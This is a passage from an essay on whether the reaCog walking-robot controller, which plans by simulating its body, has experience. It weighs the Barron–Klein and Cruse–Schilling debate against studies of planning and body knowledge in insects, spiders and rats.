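Schilling and Cruse also ran two series of 100 simulated walks, this time counting only the 18 leg joints. In one, they chose a leg at random at some point in the first ten seconds and moved the landing point of its next swing about 5 cm forward, a third of a step. The walker never became unstable, and it usually recovered its rhythm within a step. In the other, they displaced two legs. Eight of these walks became unstable, always after they displaced a middle leg and the diagonally opposite hind leg, and reaCog found a solution in all eight.

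These results are better evidence that Walknet is robust than that planning is useful. In 192 of the 200 walks, the reactive controller needed no help. In two of the other eight, slowing down was enough, because it gave a swinging leg time to land. In the remaining six, reaCog used a movement from another context, stepping backwards with a middle or hind leg. Neither series compared reaCog with a version that tried out movements directly on the body, so we can't tell from these results how many falls the internal simulation prevented.

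The walker's "real" body in the 2017 planning tests was a computer simulation that included the physics of walking. Walknet has controlled a physical robot, Hector, but not in these tests. The body model represents only the geometry of the limbs, and in the example its prediction for the right middle leg differed slightly from how the leg then moved. This version of reaCog also cannot store a solution permanently, so it would have to search again if the same problem came up an hour later.

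In *Lose a leg but not your head*, Schilling (2016) applied the method to a simulated walker that had lost a middle leg. Using its body model, reaCog tried out changes to the rules that coordinate the legs and found a set that produced stable walking on the remaining five.

### The argument against Barron and Klein

In their 2016 letter, Schilling and Cruse recommended focusing on access consciousness and reflexive consciousness instead of experience. *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (Cruse and Schilling, 2016) gives their reasons at greater length.

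Cruse and Schilling start from the premise that people can be certain only of their own experience. Someone who could observe every neuron in another person's brain would still not feel what that person feels. People attribute experience to one another by analogy, because they all have the same kind of brain. Cruse and Schilling do not think this analogy extends to insects or robots. Nobody knows which properties of the human brain produce experience, so nobody can check whether an insect has them.

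Cruse and Schilling's comparison with reaCog aims to show the problem with inferring experience from function. ReaCog does not copy the details of a mammal's or an insect's brain, but its procedures compete for control of the body, it has what Barron and Klein call a common final pathway for planning actions, and its body model has capabilities like those they consider the basis of experience. Cruse and Schilling conclude that reaCog should have experience on Barron and Klein's view. After adding certain properties to reaCog, Cruse and Schilling themselves found a strong basis for attributing some access consciousness and some reflexive consciousness to it, but no basis for attributing experience.

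Some of those additions existed only on paper. Cruse and Schilling take their account of access consciousness from the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, who defines it by the abilities to plan, guide action, reason and report verbally. ReaCog can plan and guide action but cannot reason with symbols, and the networks that would let it report its states in one-word sentences were still a proposal. The case for reflexive consciousness depends largely on diagrams of a network with an "ego" unit and a "partner" unit, which Cruse and Schilling had not built into the complete controller. In 2013 they had concluded that reaCog lacked metacognition. They changed their minds because of new arguments about how to extend it, not because a new version had passed a test.

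Cruse and Schilling also consider whether such a loose notion of access consciousness would cover a chess program, which searches for good moves by simulating them. They answer that a chess program always works in the same context, while reaCog can use a procedure from backward walking to solve a problem in forward walking. This difference is real but narrow, because every context available to the tested version of reaCog is a way of moving legs.

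Cruse and Schilling also argue that ants and bees can find their way using fairly simple, decentralised networks, with one memory for the direction and distance of food and others for landmarks. They see no evidence that insects combine this information in the integrated model that Klein and Barron describe. If they are right, the theory supports attributing experience to the robot more than to the bee. But a working network without an integrated model shows only that bees could navigate this way, and evidence from bees is needed to show that they do.

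### Could Barron and Klein accept that reaCog has experience?

In *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, Klein and Barron (2016) continued to defend the claim that insects have a basic form of experience and objected to the focus on access consciousness. Their theory allows several possible responses to the robot case.

Barron and Klein's simplest response is to agree that reaCog has experience. Nothing in their theory rules this out, because the theory concerns what a brain does. They had already argued that having few neurons is no obstacle, and Cruse and Schilling agree. Barron and Klein can hardly object that most people would find experience in a simulated stick insect incredible. Plenty of people find it incredible in bees too, and Barron and Klein reject that as an argument against bee experience.

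Still, this answer creates problems for the theory. Barron and Klein's criteria don't include planning, so if reaCog's body model is enough, the robot has experience even when it is walking normally and its planning layers are idle. Many other robots combine their sensor readings into a single estimate of their posture and movement, and some of them would presumably qualify too. Klein and Barron would have to withdraw their statement that no existing artefact they knew of met their criteria. Saying that reaCog has experience wouldn't support the theory either, because nobody has an independent way to find out whether it does.

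### Does reaCog meet their criteria?

Barron and Klein have a better answer to the version of reaCog that Schilling and Cruse tested. Barron and Klein's theory requires a model of the moving body in its surroundings, weighted by the body's needs. The tested walker sensed touch and the position, speed and torque of its joints, but it could not see or hear. Its model represented its own limbs. Schilling and Cruse write that the model would later have to include parts of the environment, such as obstacles and tools.

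Cruse and Schilling do have a network that deals with the wider world, called Navinet, which reproduces some of the ways in which desert ants and honey bees find food. It stores the positions and quality of food sources, and it responds to a landmark only when the landmark is relevant to the current destination. Their commentary counts navigation and learning among reaCog's properties. But the complete system, which supposedly has everything Barron and Klein ask for, had never been run. Cruse and Schilling had tested Navinet only on a robot with wheels and Walknet only on one with legs.

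The robot's lack of needs is a bigger gap. Cruse and Schilling state that they did not build any explicit emotional system into reaCog, and nothing in the tested walker corresponds to hunger or fatigue. The closest thing is the stability detector, a single alarm with no other needs to compete with. Klein and Barron describe several connected brain systems in insects that attach value to stimuli and relate that value to the animal's physiological state. A hungry bee may land on a flower that a well-fed one ignores. The tested walker, if placed in the same posture twice, will do the same thing both times, apart from the noise in its search.

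So the tested reaCog probably does not meet the criteria, and Barron and Klein can reject the counterexample. But an engineer could use existing technology to give reaCog a camera, a map of nearby obstacles, a battery gauge and a temperature sensor for each motor. A low battery would strengthen the motivation unit for walking to the charger, a hot motor would strengthen the one for resting, and the robot would weigh the two against each other before choosing a route. Barron and Klein would then have to accept that this robot had experience or explain what it lacked.

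They might say that a need is genuine only if the agent's survival depends on it. A starving bee dies, whereas a walking robot with a flat battery stands still until someone recharges it. This difference between animals and most robots may well matter to experience, but it isn't a difference in their models, and Barron and Klein claimed that the right kind of model is enough for experience.

### Is the body model only part of what experience requires?

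Barron and Klein could also give up the claim that an integrated body model is sufficient for experience. Experience might require something else as well, perhaps a property of living nerve cells. ReaCog would then pose no problem for their view, but their argument about insects would need the further premise that insects have this other feature, and nobody can look for it without some idea of what it is.

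A less drastic change would be to treat the model as evidence of experience whose strength depends on what else an agent has in common with people. This is compatible with Cruse and Schilling's reasoning. They accept the analogy between one person and another because human brains are of the same kind, and they regard claims about other species as speculation, but similarity comes in degrees. A bee's brain is made of living neurons, uses many of the same chemical messengers as a human brain, and evolved to keep a body fed and out of danger, whereas reaCog's neurons are equations in a computer. If a bee and a robot had the same body model, it would therefore be stronger evidence of experience in the bee.

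Barron and Klein could treat a unified body model as a reason to take experience seriously in insects, but as a much weaker reason in robots. This is probably their best available position, though it is a good deal weaker than the one they published.

It would also leave them arguing about which kind of model matters. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* bases its account on a hierarchy of forward models and uses that account to argue that insects don't have feelings. A forward model, even a good one of the whole body, doesn't settle the matter for everyone who thinks prediction is important to experience.

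### What Cruse and Schilling assumed in 2015

A year before their exchange with Barron and Klein, Cruse and Schilling assumed that experience is inherent in both access consciousness and reflexive consciousness. This assumption is in tension with their later argument. They described function and experience as "two sides of one coin" and held that a system with exactly the same functions but no experience would be impossible. They made the assumption so that they could study the functions without addressing the hard problem. But if it is true, and reaCog has access consciousness, then reaCog has experience.

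They can avoid the contradiction because they attribute only some aspects of access consciousness to reaCog. They also allow that a system might perform all the functions on their current list and still have no experience, which would mean the list was incomplete. So in 2015 they declined to say which of reaCog's structures, if any, are accompanied by experience, though they added that a machine might have experience if its functions matched the relevant brain functions closely enough. In 2017, however, Schilling and Cruse listed experience among the properties "not found" in reaCog. Their arguments better support the earlier agnosticism, since we can't tell that reaCog lacks experience if we don't know what produces it.

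However, the 2015 assumption has a consequence for evidence that is harder to avoid. Let F be any function that an agent must have in order to have experience, and let E, as before, be the hypothesis that the agent is capable of experience. Every agent with experience then has F, so the probability of having both is just P(E), and

P(E | F) = P(E) / P(F)

Learning that an agent has F makes experience more likely, unless F was already certain. Suppose the probability of experience was 2 per cent and the probability of F was 20 per cent. Finding F would then raise the probability of experience to 10 per cent.

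Cruse and Schilling can therefore say that reaCog's functions don't prove that it has experience. But if experience belongs to access and reflexive consciousness, they can't easily deny that finding the functions that define those two is some evidence of experience. Planning is one of those functions on Cleeremans's definition of access consciousness. Anyone who thinks an animal could feel pain without ever planning will reject that definition, at least as an account of what experience requires, and for them this argument doesn't make planning evidence of experience.

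Their 2015 paper also mentions Cruse's 2003 speculation that experience occurs when a recurrent neural network approaches a stable state, known as an attractor. ReaCog's motivation units settle into such states whenever it walks, so on this hypothesis it might have experience, but planning would have little to do with it. Cruse and Schilling suggest the hypothesis might cover any system with an attractor. That would be very generous, since it would include a pendulum that gradually comes to rest.

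### When is a robot similar enough to an animal?

Gutknecht's *The “Bottom-Up” Approach to Mental Life* (2015) is a largely sympathetic commentary on Cruse and Schilling's paper. He asks when a likeness between a robot and an animal is informative. Cruse and Schilling look for mental properties that emerge in reaCog, and Gutknecht says they use "emerge" in two senses. An emergent property may be one that nobody would have predicted at first sight from the parts, or one that the designers did not explicitly build in. He finds both senses unobjectionable because neither implies anything mysterious.

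The tripod gait is emergent in both ways, but planning is not, because Cruse and Schilling deliberately built the body model and the means of simulating with it, as they acknowledge. ReaCog shows that the step from having a body model to planning with it can be small, but not that planning tends to appear by itself in a system that has one.

Gutknecht then proposes three constraints on explanations of this type. The mechanism has to be biologically plausible, the robot has to remain simple enough for its builders to understand how it produces the property in question, and researchers need criteria for deciding when a robot's behaviour is similar to an animal's in the respects that matter. ReaCog does well on the second, since Cruse and Schilling can trace its choice of a backward step from one unit to the next.

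Cruse and Schilling's treatment of happiness shows why such criteria are needed. They suggested that raising the threshold of reaCog's problem detectors would make it take more risks, much as happy people do. Gutknecht asks whether this is the same kind of risk-taking. There is reason to doubt that it is, since raising a smoke alarm's threshold also makes it tolerate more danger without making it happy.

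Cruse and Schilling, in *The Bottom-Up Approach*, replied that they fully agreed with Gutknecht's view. They admitted that the happiness example was sketchy and pointed to studies of crayfish and fruit flies as better-founded cases. Their main paper had already summarised the crayfish study, by Fossat and colleagues. Stressed crayfish avoided lit areas and had raised brain serotonin, and drugs that relieve anxiety in people counteracted the effect. This matches human anxiety much more closely than the happiness example matches human happiness, because the behaviour, the brain chemistry and the response to drugs all correspond. However, the study is evidence about crayfish and does not strengthen the case that reaCog has emotions.

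Gutknecht does not criticize reaCog for using artificial neurons that lack the electrical spikes of most real ones. Cruse and Schilling want to know how functional parts such as a leg controller and a body model work together, and the physical details are secondary for that purpose. But those details may matter for experience. Some researchers have suggested that consciousness depends on large numbers of neurons spiking in synchrony, which reaCog's neurons cannot do however well it plans. A model that leaves out physical details is a good way to study planning, but it cannot settle whether they matter to experience.

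### Robots that learn the shape of their own body

ReaCog's designers supplied its body model, but an earlier robot with four legs and eight joints worked out its own. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built that robot and described it in *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling* (2006). According to Schilling and Cruse, the robot first moved at random and learned how its motor commands affected its sensor readings. It used this information to choose among a limited number of hypotheses about its body's structure. It then used the chosen model to test different ways of walking and carried out the best one with its real legs.

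The robot alternated between improving its model and improving its walk. Schilling explains that it adjusted the model whenever its sensor readings differed from the model's predictions, so it could adapt to losing all or part of a leg. The walker at the gap would have needed this ability after the accident to its front leg. Schilling doubts that the method would work as well for a six-legged robot with 18 joints, because the number of possibilities grows so quickly.

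By the definitions used so far, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot performed offline simulation with an internal body model. Its model was in one way more impressive than reaCog's because it was learned. But the robot does not come much closer than reaCog to meeting Barron and Klein's criteria. It had no need to walk anywhere, and Schilling and Cruse note that an external supervisor provided the reward that determined which way of walking was best.

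The "self" in "self-modelling" is the robot's arrangement of limbs and joints, so the term does not imply self-awareness. For the same reason, measuring how well the robot predicts its movements or recovers from damage cannot establish that it has reflexive consciousness.

Recovery from damage is not even good evidence of a body model. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues computed a large collection of walking patterns in advance for another six-legged robot, including some in which one leg never touches the ground. When this robot loses a leg, it tries patterns from the collection on its real body until one works. Schilling and Cruse point out that it has no explicit body model shared across its behaviours. Someone who saw only the recovered gaits of the two damaged robots could not tell which had simulated its own body.

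## Which animals plan by simulating their own movements?

ReaCog's builders know that it tries out steps on a body model because they designed it to, but biologists have no design to consult for an animal. A bee that flies straight to a flower may have compared several routes in advance, or it may be following one remembered direction.

*Dimensions of Cognition in an Insect, the Honeybee*, by Menzel and Giurfa, defines planning as retrieving a memory that lets an animal evaluate and compare two or more outcomes before it moves. The definition assumes only implicit knowledge, so the animal need not be aware of the comparison. It does not mention the body, and an animal could meet it by comparing places. Planning by body simulation also requires that the predicted outcomes depend on the animal's own shape and possible movements. Experiments have found knowledge of the body in some animals and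 signs of looking ahead in others, but rarely both in the same task.

### Navigation with separate memories

Cruse and Schilling argue that bees and ants can navigate without an integrated model, and they see no evidence that insects can represent the spatial relationships between arbitrary objects. Their argument rests on a network that Cruse designed with Rüdiger Wehner, a biologist who studies desert ants. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (2011), Cruse and Wehner set out to reproduce the insects' behaviour without a cognitive map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most researchers agree that such a map must at least place several locations in a single coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two points.

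The core of the network is path integration. As an ant walks, it keeps a running record of its distance and direction from the nest, which Cruse and Wehner call the current vector. Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, and finds food when its current vector is (30, 40). To get home, it walks 50 metres in a straight line back towards the nest, until the vector returns to zero. It also stores (30, 40) as a reference vector, and on its next trip it walks until the current vector matches the stored one.

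The same record can produce a shortcut. Say the ant has stored another food site at (−20, 40), and it arrives at the first site to find nothing there:

remaining route = reference vector − current vector = (−20, 40) − (30, 40) = (−50, 0)

The ant should walk 50 metres due west, along a line it has never walked. It needs only one stored vector to find this route, because walking has already updated its current vector to (30, 40). Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant took this kind of shortcut, even though their network cannot subtract one stored vector from another.

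The network also has landmark memories, each of which pairs a view with a direction to walk. As in Navinet, each memory is active only when it suits what the ant is doing. In one simulation, an ant on its way home crossed a landmark it had learned on the way out and did not respond to it. The network does not record the landmarks' order or relative positions.

Real ants can take shortcuts of the same kind. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained ants on a bare salt pan in Tunisia to run along metal channels that hid the landscape and left only a strip of sky visible. One channel led to a feeder 4.5 metres from the nest. Another, at 45 degrees to it, led to a feeder 5.7 metres away. The researchers then removed the food and opened a new channel at the nearer feeder, which ran towards the other feeder's position in one direction and away from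 it in the other.

Of 60 ants, 40 went first towards the missing feeder before turning round, compared with about 30 expected by chance. Ants that knew only the nearer feeder split almost evenly, eight one way and nine the other. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The ants concentrated their searches nearer to where the distorted compass would have put the feeder than to its true position, which an overlooked landmark would not explain.

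The ant experiment shows that a shortcut can come from path integration alone, although researchers had often treated new shortcuts as the definitive sign of a cognitive map. The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the idea of cognitive maps in the 1940s to explain how rats find their way, and *Navigating space and the developing mind* points out that even his rats' shortcuts did not strictly prove that they had such maps.

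Path integration also appears not to require a detailed model of the body. Desert ants measure distance partly by their strides. In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf attached stilts to the legs of ants that had walked to a feeder. The ants went too far on the way home because each stride now covered more ground. An ant that updated a model of its legs and used it to measure distance would have stopped sooner. The walker at the gap made a similar error when its model still contained its old leg length.

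Path integration errors build up over a journey, so ants need ways to correct them. They search in widening loops when they reach the place where the nest should be, and they use landmarks and smells. Bollig, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, found that desert ants also use encounters with other ants. None of these methods requires an ant to imagine a route before walking it.

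### The compass in the insect brain

Cruse and Schilling wrote that there was no evidence that insects integrate sensation and action as reaCog does. That claim is hard to defend given research on the insect central complex, which Klein and Barron compare with the vertebrate superior colliculus.

The central complex contains cells whose activity tracks the direction the insect is facing. *How the insect central complex could coordinate multimodal navigation* (Sun, Yue and Mangan, 2021) reviews evidence that this heading signal draws on both outside cues and the animal's own movement. A steering circuit then compares the heading with a desired one and turns the insect to reduce the difference. If a fly is facing 80 degrees clockwise from north and its goal lies at 50 degrees, the circuit should turn it 30 degrees to the left.

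Sun and colleagues built a model in which several kinds of information feed into this circuit. To follow a smell, the model sets the simulated insect's current heading as the goal. The insect keeps going while the smell grows stronger, and when the smell weakens, the model shifts the goal to one side and the insect turns. Path integration supplies another goal direction, and a further network weighs the two. All the goal directions use the same compass, so the model can combine them without a map.

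Some connections in this model are hypothetical, but the heading signal is well established. Insects can also remember a goal direction for a long time. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, kept individual fruit flies walking on a ball inside a virtual-reality display. A fly would often pick one direction and stick to it for days, turning back to it when the experimenters rotated the virtual scene.

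These findings support part of Klein and Barron's argument, since the insect brain brings several sources of information into a common frame. However, the frame is sparse. The heading gives the direction the insect is pointing, but not the position of its legs or the span of its wings. The steering circuit also uses the heading to correct a course the insect is already on.

*Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* notes that researchers have found nothing in insects comparable to the cells that represent places in the vertebrate brain. It adds that a map in an insect might depend on entirely different types of cells, so the missing evidence does not settle whether insects have one.

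### Do honey bees have a map?

The best behavioural evidence for a map in an insect comes from honey bees. In *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (2005), Menzel, Greggers and colleagues caught bees leaving the hive or a feeder, released them elsewhere and tracked them by radar. Each bee first flew the course it had been on when caught, which now led to the wrong place. It then searched slowly, with many turns, and finally flew fast and straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive. Menzel and colleagues argue that bees have a map-like memory because they can set a course from anywhere in familiar terrain and choose between two goals.

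Cruse and Wehner's network reproduces most of this. Their simulated bee searches until it comes across a familiar landmark, then flies in the direction stored with it. The network did not predict that some bees would visit the feeder first. To fit these bees, Cruse and Wehner assume that the drives to fly out and to fly home take turns controlling the bee, but they say they do not know why the outward drive should be active at all.

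*Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of whether bees' landmark memories contain compass instructions such as "fly north-east". Bees use the sun as a compass and have to allow for the time of day because the sun moves, so a bee following such an instruction with a wrong internal clock should fly the wrong way. Cheeseman and colleagues set bees' clocks back by putting them under a general anaesthetic for six hours, then released them away from home. In open country, 19 of 24 treated bees reached the hive, compared with 11 of 13 untreated ones, and the two groups took about the same time. The researchers conclude that the treated bees must have used a mental map of the terrain to set their course.

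Cheung, Collett and colleagues disagreed in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (2014). An insect can also find its way by turning until what it sees best matches a remembered view, which requires neither a map nor a compass. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline around the test site and compared the view from two release points with the view from the feeder towards the hive. From both points, the best match was close to the direction of the hive. Cheeseman and colleagues had therefore ruled out one explanation that doesn't require a map, but not view matching.

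A later experiment is harder to explain by remembered views, because the bees had never been to the place they were looking for. A honey bee that has found food uses a waggle dance to signal the food's direction and distance to other bees in the hive. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) caught bees that had followed dances for a feeder 384 metres away and released them at five distant sites. If the dance conveys only which direction to fly and how far, a displaced bee should fly about 384 metres in that direction and search around where it ends up.

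The bees began in roughly that direction, but many then searched elsewhere. Depending on the release site, between 17 and 94 per cent came closer to the real feeder than to the spot they would have reached by following the instruction. Bees from a distant hive, released at two of the same sites, mostly flew around nearby and then disappeared, so familiarity with the area evidently matters.

The three highest percentages came from sites east of the feeder, where the hive also lay to the west. Some of those bees may have approached the feeder because they were trying to get home. Wang and colleagues left the final straight flight home out of their analysis and argue that memories of the way home would not lead a bee to the feeder. Their interpretation seems more natural, but the layout makes the 94 per cent figure less clear-cut evidence for it than it first appears.

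Bees may also anticipate what they will see on the way. *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* (Wang, Mach and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the dancing bees had flown to their feeder along a gravel road. The researchers let other bees follow the dances, then released them at the hive, beside a similar road, or on level grassland only 185 metres from that second road. All 21 bees released at the hive first flew a straight course, as did 19 of the 24 released beside the second road and 12 of the 21 released on the grassland. Bees released beside the second road also searched along it, much as the dancers had flown along theirs. Control experiments made it unlikely that bees simply like to follow roads.

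If this is right, a dance calls up a memory of landscape that the follower has seen on other flights, and the follower expects to see it again. It would form this prediction before the flight, which neither path integration nor matching a current view provides. Bees can also correct their course without such a prediction. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, forced bees to fly through tunnels that led them off course, and the bees turned towards the food as soon as they came out, as they would if they were using path integration.

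A compromise between the two sides is possible. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) carried bumblebees from the hive entrance to a feeder, so the bees had no outward walk from which to calculate the way home. The bees still set off in straight lines, mostly in the direction that had led home under the lighting they were trained with. When that direction kept failing, they learned a new one without losing the old. Patel and colleagues suggest that an insect could link many such vectors to familiar places and so form a "vector map" without a single picture of the whole area. Voegeli and colleagues hesitate to propose this for ants, because they know of no evidence that ants attach stored vectors to any place except the nest. In bees, something map-like now looks more likely than it did when Cruse and Schilling wrote in 2016.

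A map of places is not a model of the body. Such a map would let a bee compare two flower patches before leaving the hive, but researchers have not yet shown that bees do this.

### Flies and bees that know their own size

Small animals have some knowledge of their bodies, and the clearest case closely resembles the invented walker's problem. A walking fruit fly looks at a gap before deciding whether to climb across. According to *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion*, flies attempt the strenuous crossing only when they see a chance of succeeding. An adult fly's size depends on the food and temperature it had as a larva, and experienced small flies don't attempt some gaps that their larger siblings still try to cross.

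Flies have to learn how big they are. Those kept from seeing after they hatch, or raised in featureless surroundings, try to climb across gaps that are far too wide. Flies raised in the light among visible structures later make choices that suit their size, and they do not need to practise climbing to do so. Flies seem to start out treating themselves as very large, then correct this while walking, based on how the edges of objects shift across their eyes. Presumably a larger fly moves further with each step, so nearby edges shift more.

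This is a learned representation of the fly's own body, stored for later use, and the fly consults it before acting. It is less clear that the fly simulates anything. A single comparison would be enough:

attempt the crossing if gap width < k × body size

Here k is a constant that evolution could have set. Unlike the walker at the gap, the fly could decide using one stored number, without predicting how the climb would go.

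Bumblebees adjust their posture as well. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues describe an experiment by Ravi and colleagues in which bees of different sizes flew through openings in a wall. Bees inspected an opening from several angles before going through. Larger bees avoided small openings that smaller bees accepted, and they spent longer inspecting narrow ones. When the opening was about as wide as a bee's wingspan or narrower, the bee angled its body to avoid hitting the sides.

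The bee's behaviour is better evidence of a body model than the fly's, because it depends on the bee's shape as well as its size. Turning helps only because a bumblebee is shorter from head to tail than across its outstretched wings. But a bee could have a rule for this too, such as turning further the narrower the opening looks relative to its wingspan. It might have learned the rule by bumping into plants.

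Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the bee's body. They could fix a lightweight rod along its back, so that flying sideways no longer helped, and let it get used to the rod in open space. If the bee then chose a different way through its first narrow opening, without trying to fly sideways first, it would be hard to explain that choice by a rule learned from collisions. ReaCog passes a test of this kind when it uses a backward step to solve a problem in forward walking, but the bee experiment did not include one.

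Chittka and colleagues count knowledge of body size, along with signs of emotion, attention and active sleep, among many findings that together make insect experience more probable, but they say explicitly that none of this evidence makes it certain. Their review also mentions a study in which locusts' perception of their body size matched their actual size, so this ability is probably not limited to insects that fly home to a nest.

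Dragonflies provide strong evidence of a forward model. A hunting dragonfly keeps its eyes on a flying insect while turning its own body to intercept it, and each turn would sweep the prey's image across its eyes unless the head compensated. For *Internal Models Direct Dragonfly Interception Steering* (2015), Matteo Mischiati and colleagues filmed the head and body separately. They found that the head turned to compensate for both the body's rotation and the prey's expected movement, too quickly to be reacting to a slip of the image. Visual feedback guided the head mainly when the prey moved unexpectedly.

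The dragonfly therefore predicts how its own steering will change what it sees, which solves the re-afference problem. It uses this model the whole time it is flying after its prey. There is no sign that it compares several lines of attack before take-off, and it would have little time to do so, because the hunt lasts a fraction of a second.

### Jumping spiders that take detours

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, is a more promising candidate for planning. These spiders often take detours to reach their prey, sometimes losing sight of it on the way.

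Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species, *Portia* and its relatives, in *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016). Each spider began at the top of a tower, from which it could see one box that contained prey and another that did not. The boxes were too far away to leap to, and water surrounded the platform below. To reach the prey without getting wet, the spider had to climb down and take the correct one of two roundabout walkways. Once it had climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to get to the right one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

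A spider that succeeds has chosen a route before starting on it and remembered the choice, or at least remembered enough to choose later. It can't simply be keeping the prey in sight and heading toward it. In these respects, this behavior comes closer to Menzel and Giurfa's definition of planning than anything known from ants.

*Portia* may choose its route by simple rules. In *Scanning and Route Selection in the Jumping Spider Portia labiata* (1999), Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew watched where the spiders looked when one of two routes had a gap in it. The spiders' behaviour suggested that they move their gaze from the prey along any continuous horizontal feature and turn it back when the feature ends. Their gaze would therefore tend to settle on the near end of the unbroken route, which they then walk towards.

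With these rules, the spider searches for a route by eye, much as a person might solve a printed maze by running a finger back from the exit. It tests routes before walking them, but it does this on the scene in front of it rather than on an internal model. Afterwards, it has to remember a place to head for.

Neither experiment required the spider to take its own body into account. A better test would offer it two routes that differed only in whether it could cross them. For example, each route could have a gap, one slightly shorter than the spider's longest leap and the other slightly longer. If large and small spiders at the top of the tower chose different routes, they would be using knowledge of their bodies to choose in advance. Even that result could come from a comparison like the fruit fly's, applied to a distant gap.

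### Rats that look ahead

Researchers have come closest to watching an animal make a plan in rats. In the 1930s, psychologists noticed that a rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head towards one path and then the other before choosing. They called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths without walking down them. In his review *Vicarious Trial and Error* (2016), the neuroscientist David Redish reports that rats do this most when they know the options but have not yet formed a habit, and less as the route becomes automatic. We would expect this pattern if the rats were pausing to deliberate.

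The rat may be moving its head only because it is hesitating or getting a better look. Recordings from the hippocampus, which mammals need for navigation and some kinds of memory, are more informative than the head movements. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Once researchers have recorded which cells fire where, they can infer from the cells firing at a given moment which place those cells represent. This is usually where the rat is.

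In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point* (2007), Adam Johnson and Redish found that when a rat paused at a choice point, the position represented by its CA3 neurons briefly moved ahead of it, down one path and then the other. Redish adds in a review that cells in the ventral striatum that respond to reward also become active at choice points. The rat's brain thus appears to have both parts of a planner: a way to generate possible outcomes and a way to score them.

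Other results make it doubtful that every such sweep is part of a plan. Abraham Vollan and colleagues, in *Left–Right-Alternating Theta Sweeps in Entorhinal–Hippocampal Maps of Space* (2025), found that sweeps run outwards from a rat's position several times a second as it moves, alternating between left and right. They occur even in open spaces with no fork, and reach into places where the rat has never been. The alternation at a fork might therefore be one case of a regular scan of the surroundings. A rat could still use the scan to choose a path, even if the scan is automatic.

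When a rat rests or pauses, its place cells often replay a route in a fraction of the time it takes to walk it. In some tasks, the replay runs towards the goal the rat is about to visit, which looks like rehearsal of the next journey. But in a maze with many arms, replay seemed to serve memory more than decision, as Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported in *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice* (2021).

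These are all correlations between brain activity and behaviour. *Volitional Activation of Remote Place Representations with a Hippocampal Brain–Machine Interface* (Chongxi Lai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rats could control the activity. The rats first explored a virtual arena by running on a ball, while a computer learned to read their position from the hippocampus. The researchers then disconnected the ball, so that only hippocampal activity could change what the rats saw. The rats could still move to a distant goal in the arena by activating the cells that represented it. In another task, each rat's own position stayed fixed, and the rats could move an object to the goal and keep it there for several seconds.

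This shows that a rat, guided by a reward, can call up and hold a representation of a place it is not in. Planning a route would be difficult without some such ability. However, the task did not require the rat to compare two routes, and the display gave it continuous feedback on how well it was doing, which a rat at a fork does not have.

As far as these recordings show, a rat simulates a place when activity sweeps down a path. The cells represent positions in the maze, and the computer in Lai's experiment needed only those positions to move the rat or the object. Laboratory maze corridors are flat and wide enough for any rat, so leg length does not affect which path a rat chooses. Rats surely have models of their bodies too, and the brain might combine them with sweeps when a rat decides whether to jump, but the experiments on sweeps and replay were not designed to test this.

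Monkeys provide better evidence of brain activity that represents a movement while the animal keeps still. *Neural Correlates of Mental Rehearsal in Dorsal Premotor Cortex* (2004), by Paul Cisek and John Kalaska, reports on monkeys trained to move a cursor to targets by reaching. At other times the monkeys kept still and watched the cursor perform the same task. Most of the task-related cells in the premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements, were active in the same patterns as when the monkeys reached. This is much closer to simulating a movement, but it falls short of planning ahead, since the monkeys were following a familiar task and had no alternatives to weigh.

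### Why researchers write "episodic-like"

People who remember last year's holiday, or imagine next year's, usually say they relive or picture it. The psychologist Endel Tulving included this experience in his definition of episodic memory, which he tied to an awareness of oneself in the remembered past. On that definition, nobody can establish that an animal has episodic memory by watching what it does.

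Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson studied scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later. In *Episodic-Like Memory During Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays* (1998), they let the birds hide peanuts and wax worms. The jays prefer the worms when they are fresh. Jays that had learned that worms go bad looked for the worms after four hours and for the peanuts after about five days. The birds had remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

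Clayton and Dickinson called this memory "episodic-like" because it had the content of an episodic memory but their experiment could not show whether a jay relives the moment it hid the worm. Other researchers have since used the term for rats and many other animals. It lets them study how an animal stores and uses information about an event without claiming that the animal experiences anything in doing so.

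Redish compares vicarious trial and error with episodic future thinking, the human ability to imagine oneself in a coming situation. The comparison is reasonable as a description of function, since both involve representing an absent place or event and using that representation to choose. Researchers can tell from place cell activity which part of the maze the rat's brain is representing, but not whether the rat pictures it.

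## Can people simulate movement without experiencing it?

Cruse and Schilling think the search for the neural basis of experience has to begin with people, because researchers can ask a person, but not a rat, what they picture at a fork in a maze. If people can simulate a movement without experiencing it, an animal might too.

### The masked square

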